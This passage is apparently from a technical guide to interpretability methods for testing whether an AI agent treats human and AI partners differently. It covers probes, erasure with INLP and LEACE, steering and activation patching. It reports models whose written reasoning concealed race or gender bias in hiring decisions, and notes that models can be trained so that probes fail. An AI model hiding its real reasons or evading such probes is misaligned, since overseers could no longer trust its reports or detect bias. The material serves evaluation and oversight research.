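Another option is to test the probe on statements that lack the old cues. Garg gives an example from research on whether language models represent truth. Researchers trained a probe on true and false statements comparing two numbers, then tested it on statements about Spanish–English translation. The probe scored 97% on the translations. A classifier trained on the wording of the number statements scored 49%, about chance, so that wording can't explain the probe's accuracy.

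### A probe at the floor doesn't clear the agent

Suppose an agent shares whenever a request is longer than a certain number of words. In the original messages, length predicts partner type with 84% accuracy. If the errors are evenly divided between the two types, the agent will share with 84% of AI partners and only 16% of human ones, a cooperation gap of 68 points. To do this, it needs to compute only the length of the message. A probe for partner type might score exactly 84%, matching the floor for length and recovering none of the headroom, despite the large cooperation gap.

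Headroom measures only whether the activations reveal more than a simple cue does. Swaps, and interventions such as erasing the information from the activations, test whether the agent uses the cue. If a swap has found a gap, a probe at the floor is therefore no reason to dismiss it.

The developers can, however, check whether the probe has found a representation of partner type or only of message length. They apply the probe trained on unlabelled messages to episodes that state the partner's type, using the same messages under both labels. A probe that detects only length will give nearly the same output under both. If the output moves towards "AI" when the label changes from human to AI, the probe has probably found something closer to partner type. If the output doesn't move, the probe may still have found more than length, because the agent may represent stated and inferred types in different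 places.

### Why a probe can score too low

A probe can score low even when the information is there, but Belinkov notes that researchers often take a low score to mean that the property is absent.

**The encoding may not suit the probe.** In the Othello network discussed earlier, Garg's linear probe reached only 0.74 accuracy until he labelled the discs relative to the player about to move, which raised it to 0.99. A property may also be spread along many directions. *Telling FIBS* (2026) argues this about deception, and reports highly effective probes in a setting where an earlier study found them ineffective. The developers can try a more flexible probe, but they should repeat the random-label control, because flexible probes memorise more easily.

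**The probe may read from the wrong layer or at the wrong moment.** *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which a linear classifier separated true from false statements well in a model's early and middle layers, but less well in later ones. The best layer can also depend on the property. In one 32-layer model that Choo and colleagues studied, it was the 7th for one property of a request and the 16th for another. Timing matters too, because an agent that infers its partner's type from the third message can't represent it after the first.

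**There may be too little training data.** Garg trained his Othello probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the original researchers had used, so he treats his scores as lower bounds. The developers' probe has only 512 training episodes in each split. They can train it on a quarter, half and then all of these episodes. If accuracy is still rising when they use all of them, they need more. They can also train the same kind of probe to predict something the agent must know, such as the size of the request. If that probe fails too, the problem is probably in the method.

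**The test partners may differ from the training partners.** If the probe scores lower on new partners, it may have learned the wrong cue, or the new partners may be harder to tell apart. Garg separated these explanations using small networks trained to combine the results of several studies. When he changed the kind of data the networks received, the probes' R² for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. Most of the drop occurred because the new data was less informative, not because the networks represented the quantity less well. The ceiling, or the highest R² the data allowed, fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the share of headroom the probes recovered rose from 78% to 82%.

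The developers should therefore estimate a new floor and ceiling for each group of partners. If the probe's accuracy falls from 91% to 80% on a new group with a floor of 76% and a ceiling of 84%, it still covers half the gap between floor and ceiling. If the ceiling has instead stayed at 94%, they should train a new probe on the new partners. If the new probe does well, the agent's activations do contain information about partner type, and the old probe had learned a direction that works only for the partners it was trained on.

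Developers can also train a model in ways that make activation probes fail, so a low score is especially weak evidence when nobody knows how the model was trained.

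## Testing whether the agent uses the information

To find out whether an agent uses the information about partner type that a probe can read from its activations, developers have to change those activations and see whether the agent's choices change. They can erase the information, shift the activations towards "human" or "AI", or copy activations between the two versions of a matched episode.

### Why encoded information may go unused

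Suppose an agent has two activations, partner type affects only the first, and the rest of the network computes the decision from the second. A probe on the first activation would identify the partner, but changing that activation would not change the decision. An agent may also use partner type only for something else, such as choosing how formally to write. Or it may be so inclined to share that it would do so regardless of any fact about its partner.

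Information can also affect an agent's behaviour without guiding it as expected. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a language model negotiate the sale of a car. The copies had to agree on ten terms, including price, colour and warranty, and each had its own randomly drawn priorities. In some conditions, one or both received a ranked list of the other's priorities.

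The agents understood these lists. By the middle of a negotiation, informed buyers were right about more than 70% of the preferences they attributed to the seller in their written reasoning. But knowing the buyer's priorities did not help the seller. On a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the ideal deal, informed sellers averaged 0.40, compared with 0.45 when neither side had a list. Buyers facing an informed seller averaged 0.72, up from 0.65.

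The sellers did respond to what they knew, because they moved their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted. But they got little in return. The first price either side proposed was a much better predictor of the final price than how much the two sides cared about price. When the agents had to name a concession and a demand before each offer, deals were no more efficient, and the share of informed negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

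Someone who knew only that the sellers' beliefs were accurate would probably have predicted the opposite result. Similarly, an agent that correctly identifies human partners might favour them, penalise them or treat them no differently. The study took the sellers' beliefs from the models' written reasoning, so it doesn't show which activations affected the offers.

### Amnesic probing

If a model uses a property, removing that property from its activations should change its behaviour. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a test and applied it to BERT, an early language model that predicts words. They removed each property with iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

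1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses.
3. Repeat until no new classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

Any edit may damage a model, so they also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows three of the six properties they studied. BERT's word predictions were 94% accurate before any edit.

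| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Word prediction with the property erased | Word prediction with random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92% | 32% | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 94% | 86% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 94% | 94% |

A probe detected fairly well whether a word began a phrase, but erasing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much erasing the property affected performance (a rank correlation of about 0.09), although six properties are too few to measure this well.

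The result also depended on the task. When BERT had to predict hidden words, erasing information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy by 1.5 points, while erasing random directions lowered it by 0.4. An agent may likewise ignore its partner's type in one setting and use it in another, so developers should erase that information in the kind of episode they care about.

In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased property back to the model as an extra input and retrained the final step. If performance recovers, losing the property can account for the damage. Performance recovered for five of the six properties. For the sixth, a word's grammatical role in the sentence, accuracy returned only to 74%, so INLP had also removed other useful information when it deleted 738 directions to erase that property.

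### Erasing with LEACE

*LEACE* (2023) introduced an erasure method that usually removes far less than INLP. In its repeat of the part-of-speech experiment, with 18 categories, INLP removed 360 directions and still left some of the information behind, while LEACE removed 17. For a property with two values, such as partner type, LEACE removes one direction.

The method relies on a theorem that linear classifiers fail exactly when every class has the same average activations. Failing means doing no better than a classifier that gives every episode the same answer, as measured by any convex loss, such as the one used to fit the probe. Equal averages lead to failure because a linear classifier's average loss is at least as large as it would be if each activation were replaced by its class average. When those averages are equal, the replacement makes all the episodes look the same, so the classifier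 must give them all the same answer.

LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, on average:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x and r(x) | The activations before and after the edit |
| μ | The average activations over all episodes |
| W | Whitening, which rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1 |
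| P | Projection onto the direction that separates the class averages after whitening |
| W⁺ | The reverse of whitening |

Suppose an agent has two activations and equal numbers of human and AI partners. After whitening, its average activations are (0.6, 0) for AI partners and (−0.6, 0) for human partners. The overall average is (0, 0), and the averages for the two partner types differ only in the first coordinate.

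1. **Whiten.** Suppose one episode's activations become (0.9, 0.4).
2. **Project.** P keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero, giving (0.9, 0).
3. **Subtract.** The episode moves to (0, 0.4). The same step moves both class averages to (0, 0).
4. **Reverse the whitening.** If this turns (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b), the original activations were (2.2, 1.7) and the edited ones are (0.4, 0.8).

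Before the edit, the difference between the types accounted for 0.36 of the first coordinate's variance of 1, leaving a standard deviation of 0.8 within each type. If the activations follow a bell curve within each type, the best linear probe would have been right about 77% of the time. After the edit, it is right 50% of the time.

Mean projection is a simpler method that also makes the averages equal, but without whitening first. Here it would move the activations by an average squared distance of 8.2, compared with 5 for LEACE. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that both methods were more precise than INLP. Because the two gave very similar results and mean projection requires less computation, the paper recommends trying mean projection first.

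Developers can then test the agent as follows:

1. **Fit the eraser on separate episodes.** The guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to fit it, so writers and AI models that appear in the test should not appear in the fitting data.
2. **Erase at every layer, in order.** Otherwise a later layer may work out the partner's type again from the text. Each layer's eraser has to be fitted after editing the layers before it, because those edits change what the layer receives.
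3. **Check the erasure.** Train a new probe on the edited activations, and score it on new episodes.
4. **Rerun the matched pairs** with partner type erased, and again with a random direction erased.

The choice of erasure method affects how large the effect appears. *LEACE* reports that erasing part of speech from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. An older method, SAL, raised it to 3.24, and erasing random directions left it at 0.69. SAL alone would have made part of speech seem more important than it was, because SAL also damaged other information.

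### Erasure in the invented example

The developers erase the partner-type direction and rerun the 400 pairs, then do the same with a random direction.

| Edit | Cooperation gap (invented) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 points | 3.9 to 12.1 |
| Partner-type direction erased | 2 points | −2.0 to 6.0 |
| Random direction erased | 7.5 points | 3.5 to 11.5 |

To judge whether erasure reduced the gap, the developers should calculate an interval for the reduction itself. They should base it on the change within each pair, because the same 400 pairs produced both gaps. The first gap's interval excludes zero and the second's includes it, but this doesn't show that erasure worked, because the same would be true of gaps of 4.2 and 3.8 points, which are almost equal. The overlap between the two intervals doesn't show that the gap stayed the same, either.

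For each pair, they subtract the score after erasure from the score before it, where a score is +1, 0 or −1 as in the original analysis. The 400 differences add up to 24, so the average reduction is 6 points. If their squares add up to 112, the variance is

112/400 − 0.06² = 0.2764,

and the standard error is √(0.2764/400), or 2.6 points. The 95% interval for the reduction is about 0.8 to 11.2 points.

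The comparison with the random direction matters more, because it accounts for damage that any edit might do. Erasing partner type left a gap 5.5 points smaller than erasing the random direction did. If the squares of those differences add up to 108, the interval is about 0.4 to 10.6 points. This is evidence that the erased direction mattered, but the effect could be very small. Running each episode ten times would give a more precise estimate.

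The developers also can't say that the gap is gone. The 90% interval for the remaining 2-point gap runs from about −1.4 to 5.4 points, so it fails the equivalence test because its upper end exceeds the 5-point tolerance.

A single random direction is a weak control. With 4,096 activations, a random direction carries on average only 1/4,096 of the total variance, so erasing it hardly changes anything. The developers should try many random directions, as well as a direction for something the agent clearly encodes but that is unrelated to partner type, such as the topic of the request. They can scale that edit to move the activations as far as erasing partner type does.

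Researchers should report both sharing rates as well as the gap between them, because an edit that broke the agent so that it never shared would also produce a gap of zero. The agent originally favoured AI-sounding partners on small requests and human-sounding partners on large ones, so they should also check that both differences have shrunk.

### Shifting activations along the probe's direction

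Erasure removes the distinction between human and AI partners. Steering keeps it and moves the activations towards one side:

h′ = h + αcu

Here h is the activations, u is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, and c is the distance along u between the average AI and average human activations. Setting α = 1 moves the average human-sounding episode to the average AI-sounding episode's original position along u.

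1. **Choose several strengths**, such as α = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.
2. **Steer both versions of each pair**, the human-sounding one towards "AI" and the AI-sounding one towards "human".
3. **Record the agent's choices** at each strength.
4. **Repeat with random directions**, using shifts of the same size.

If the agent uses the partner's type, its choices should change gradually and in opposite directions for the two versions. In the invented example, the developers can predict more specifically that steering towards "AI" should make the agent share more on small requests and slightly less on large ones. If the agent shares more on both, the direction may represent something like general generosity instead of partner type.

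The agent's explanations are a poor measure of whether steering worked. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered the language model Qwen 2.5-7B while it played simple economic games. To find a direction for altruism, they had the model answer 50 moral dilemmas with altruistic and non-altruistic instructions, then took the difference between its average activations under the two sets of instructions. Another language model rated how altruistic the steered answers sounded.

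Steering towards altruism often changed the model's play as intended. In the Dictator Game, where a player decides how much of $100 to give away, the average gift rose from $15 to as much as $55. Steering away from altruism worked less well. At moderate strengths the model became slightly more selfish, but at higher strengths its offers rose again.

The model's actions sometimes didn't match what it wrote. In a game about making up for an earlier harm, the strongest steering tripled the altruism ratings, but the amount the model paid rose by only half. In a game about trusting a partner who had broken its trust before, stronger steering along a forgiveness direction made the model sound more forgiving but act less forgivingly. It wrote about rebuilding confidence carefully and sent small amounts, around $30.

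Sun and Zhang also found partly separate directions for the model's own altruism and for how altruistic it expected others to be. An agent may share less with humans because it expects less from them, so this finding could help explain a cooperation gap. Developers could ask a copy of a steered agent to predict its partner's next move, and see whether steering changes the prediction as well as the agent's choice to share.

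#### When a shift is too large

A strong shift can push activations outside the range the network normally produces, where its behaviour is weak evidence of how it works in ordinary use. At high strengths, Sun and Zhang's model gave reasons that didn't match its choices and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so they based most of their analysis on moderate strengths.

*Why Steering Works* (2026) models steering on the assumption that outputs become less reliable as activations move away from their normal range. According to *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), the shift often has to be at least as large as the activations themselves to have the desired effect. The paper proposes moving the shifted activations back towards the normal range.

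Even a moderate shift in activations can produce abnormal outputs if the activations' normal range is curved. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) studied tasks such as finding which day comes four days after Monday. When the researchers moved activations in a straight line from one answer to another, the outputs strayed far from anything the model normally produced. When they moved activations along a curve fitted to real ones, the outputs stayed close to normal.

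An average can also hide many shifts in the wrong direction. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that a standard steering method often has the opposite of its intended effect, and attributes this partly to "sharp" directions, along which a tiny shift causes large, erratic changes. Steering along these directions alone reversed the intended behaviour 53–100% of the time, depending on the condition. Developers should therefore report both the average change and how many episodes shifted as intended.

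### Copying activations between matched episodes

Copying, usually called activation patching, avoids the need to choose a strength because the inserted activations come from a real run of the agent.

1. **Run the AI-sounding version** of a pair and save the activations at one layer, at the last token before the decision.
2. **Run the human-sounding version**, replace its activations at the same place with the saved ones, and let the agent continue.
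3. **Record whether the agent now shares** as it would with the AI-sounding partner.
4. **Copy in the opposite direction**, from the human-sounding version to the AI-sounding one.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains why it is useful to copy activations in both directions. If an agent shares with the AI-sounding partner but not the human-sounding one, copying activations from the AI-sounding version to the human-sounding version shows which ones are enough to restore sharing. Copying them the other way shows which ones the agent needs in order to share.

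Copying all the activations at one place transfers everything that differs between the two versions, including any difference in vagueness or tone. In the last layers, it may simply transfer the finished decision. To isolate partner type, developers can copy only the part along the probe's direction:

h′ = h_human + [(h_AI − h_human) · u]u

If this changes the agent's choices almost as much as copying everything does, the direction accounts for most of the wording's effect at that point in the network.

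The developers in the invented example should test all 400 pairs, or choose pairs from one set of runs and test them in another. If they tested only the 52 pairs in which the agent shared only with the AI-sounding partner, many of those choices would change on a rerun even without an edit. As a placebo, they can copy activations between two human-sounding versions of the same request.

Matched pairs suit this method because both versions are ordinary messages. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that researchers' conclusions can depend on how they alter the input for the comparison run, and gave tentative evidence that some alterations make models behave abnormally. It recommends replacing words with similar ones, which is close to what a careful cue swap does.

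### A hiring study that combined swaps with internal edits

The closest completed test of this kind concerns race and gender. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview job applicants. They used real résumés from information technology workers and changed only the names, to suggest a Black or White candidate, or a man or a woman. Each prompt also included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

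These instructions seemed to work with simple prompts. In the four open models tested (Gemma-2 27B, two sizes of Gemma-3 and Mistral Small 24B), interview rates differed by race by less than 2 percentage points. The researchers then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, location and description of its culture, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences of up to 12 points appeared, always favouring Black over White candidates and women over men.

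Three leading commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also showed differences of 6 to 9 points by race when the prompt described Meta and asked for a yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed the difference, but it returned when the prompt also demanded a highly selective process. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in this last test, because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.)

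The models' reasoning never revealed the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but its reasoning didn't mention race or gender for any of them.

The researchers also ran, in effect, a cue swap. They removed the names and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. The open models again favoured the candidates whose university suggested that they were Black.

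#### Editing the race and gender directions

Karvonen and Marks could edit only the open models, because this requires access to the activations. They did it in four steps:

1. **Average the activations** for each group, using a separate set of artificial decision scenarios instead of the résumés.
2. **Find a direction** for race and another for gender. They took the difference between the two groups' averages, divided each activation by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1.
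3. **Find the midpoint** between the two groups along each direction.
4. **Move every activation to the midpoint** at every token and layer while the model reads a résumé.

For one direction u with midpoint b, the edit is

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

The differences in interview rates usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5 points. The edit also worked in the university test, even though the directions came from other scenarios that signalled race more openly. This suggests the models had been responding to the race that a university implied, though universities also differ in prestige and location.

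The intervention lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for the larger Gemma-3 model, and 3.7 for the smaller one. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. Moving activations to the midpoint was important for the Gemma-3 models, because setting them to zero along these directions left the models unable to give valid answers.

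The edit doesn't guarantee linear erasure. Dividing by the standard deviations changes the direction, so moving activations along it usually leaves some of the difference between the groups' averages, and a new probe might still detect race. The main text also reports no control with random directions. Acceptance rates changed little, so general damage is an unlikely explanation for the result, but such a control would test that directly.

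#### What carries over to partner type

Developers can use almost the same procedure here. They can swap the cues to whether the partner is human or AI in realistic episodes, use separate data to find the partner-type direction, edit that direction, and run the swap again.

The edit is less certain to work as well for partner type. Nobody appears to have published the same combination of tests for human and AI partners. An agent may not represent partner type along the same single direction in short messages, long conversations and patterns of play. The hiring models also made a single decision about a fixed document, whereas an agent in a long interaction keeps receiving new evidence about its partner.

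Partner type may also have more legitimate uses than race does in hiring. A hiring model doesn't need a candidate's race, but an agent may need its partner's type to decide whether to send a spreadsheet or a plain explanation. Developers should check that their edit hasn't made the agent worse at communicating with humans or AIs.

### When erasure misleads

#### Correlated information

If AI partners tend to be more competent than human ones, erasing information about partner type may also erase some of the agent's information about competence. The gap in cooperation could then close even if the agent had responded only to competence.

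Suppose 80% of AI partners and 40% of human partners are competent, and one of the agent's internal scores is 1 for competent partners and 0 for others. The average score is then 0.8 for AI partners and 0.4 for humans, and an eraser has to make these averages equal. It can give every partner the same score, which removes the information about who is competent, or it can raise the humans' scores by 0.4 relative to the AI partners' scores, which makes a competent human score higher than a competent AI.

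He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is general. If the erased property is associated with a useful category, no edit can equalise the averages both overall and within each category while preserving a linear signal about the category.

They also measured the effect in about 19,000 chest X-rays. They erased information about whether a patient had a chest tube, which is strongly associated with a collapsed lung. A linear classifier then became much worse at detecting collapsed lungs, and its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.73.

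#### Information that remains within subgroups

After the same erasure, classifiers could still detect chest tubes among patients who shared a diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.87 before. He and colleagues call this conditional leakage.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the second whitened coordinate averages 0.5 for AI partners and −0.5 for humans on small requests, and the reverse on large ones. If the two sizes are equally common, both partner types average zero overall, so LEACE leaves the coordinate unchanged. But an agent that knows the size of the request can still use the coordinate to tell AI partners from humans. Developers should therefore train new probes and measure the gap separately for small and large requests.

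He and colleagues also propose a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each category but leaves differences between categories in place. This version kept the AUROC for collapsed lungs at 0.87 and left about as much conditional leakage as the original.

For a cooperating agent, the categories could be competent and less competent partners. If erasing partner type within each category closes the gap, competence alone can't explain the gap. If the gap closes only when the developers erase partner type overall, competence becomes a more likely explanation. If the standard permits the agent to respond to partners' past moves, the categories could also be partners with good and bad records of those moves. The method needs enough episodes in every combination of partner type and category, and it works only for properties with two values.

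#### Nonlinear traces

Two groups of activations can have the same average and still differ. For example, an activation might always be near zero for human partners but either strongly positive or strongly negative for AI partners, and its average could be the same for both. A later layer of the agent could use this difference even though no linear probe could.

He and colleagues found that, after LEACE, linear classifiers could barely detect the erased attributes in new face images (AUROC 0.54 to 0.55), but small neural networks detected them well (0.86 to 0.90). So if a cooperation gap remains after erasure, the agent may still be using information about partner type that LEACE did not remove.

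Removing every trace of partner type is harder and always loses some information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that the edited activations can keep at most H(X | T), the information in the original activations X beyond what they reveal about partner type T. If the activations always reveal the type, and half the partners are human, the unavoidable loss is only one bit. But the paper notes that this limit may be unachievable for some data, and existing methods often lose much more.

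#### Training after the edit

The effects of erasure may also not last if the agent keeps learning. *LEACE* reports another experiment, which erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Before erasure, a classifier that predicted each person's profession was more accurate for one gender than the other in many professions. Erasure reduced a summary measure of that difference from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when the classifier was retrained on the edited representations. Developers who erase partner type from an agent and then train it further should run the swap again.
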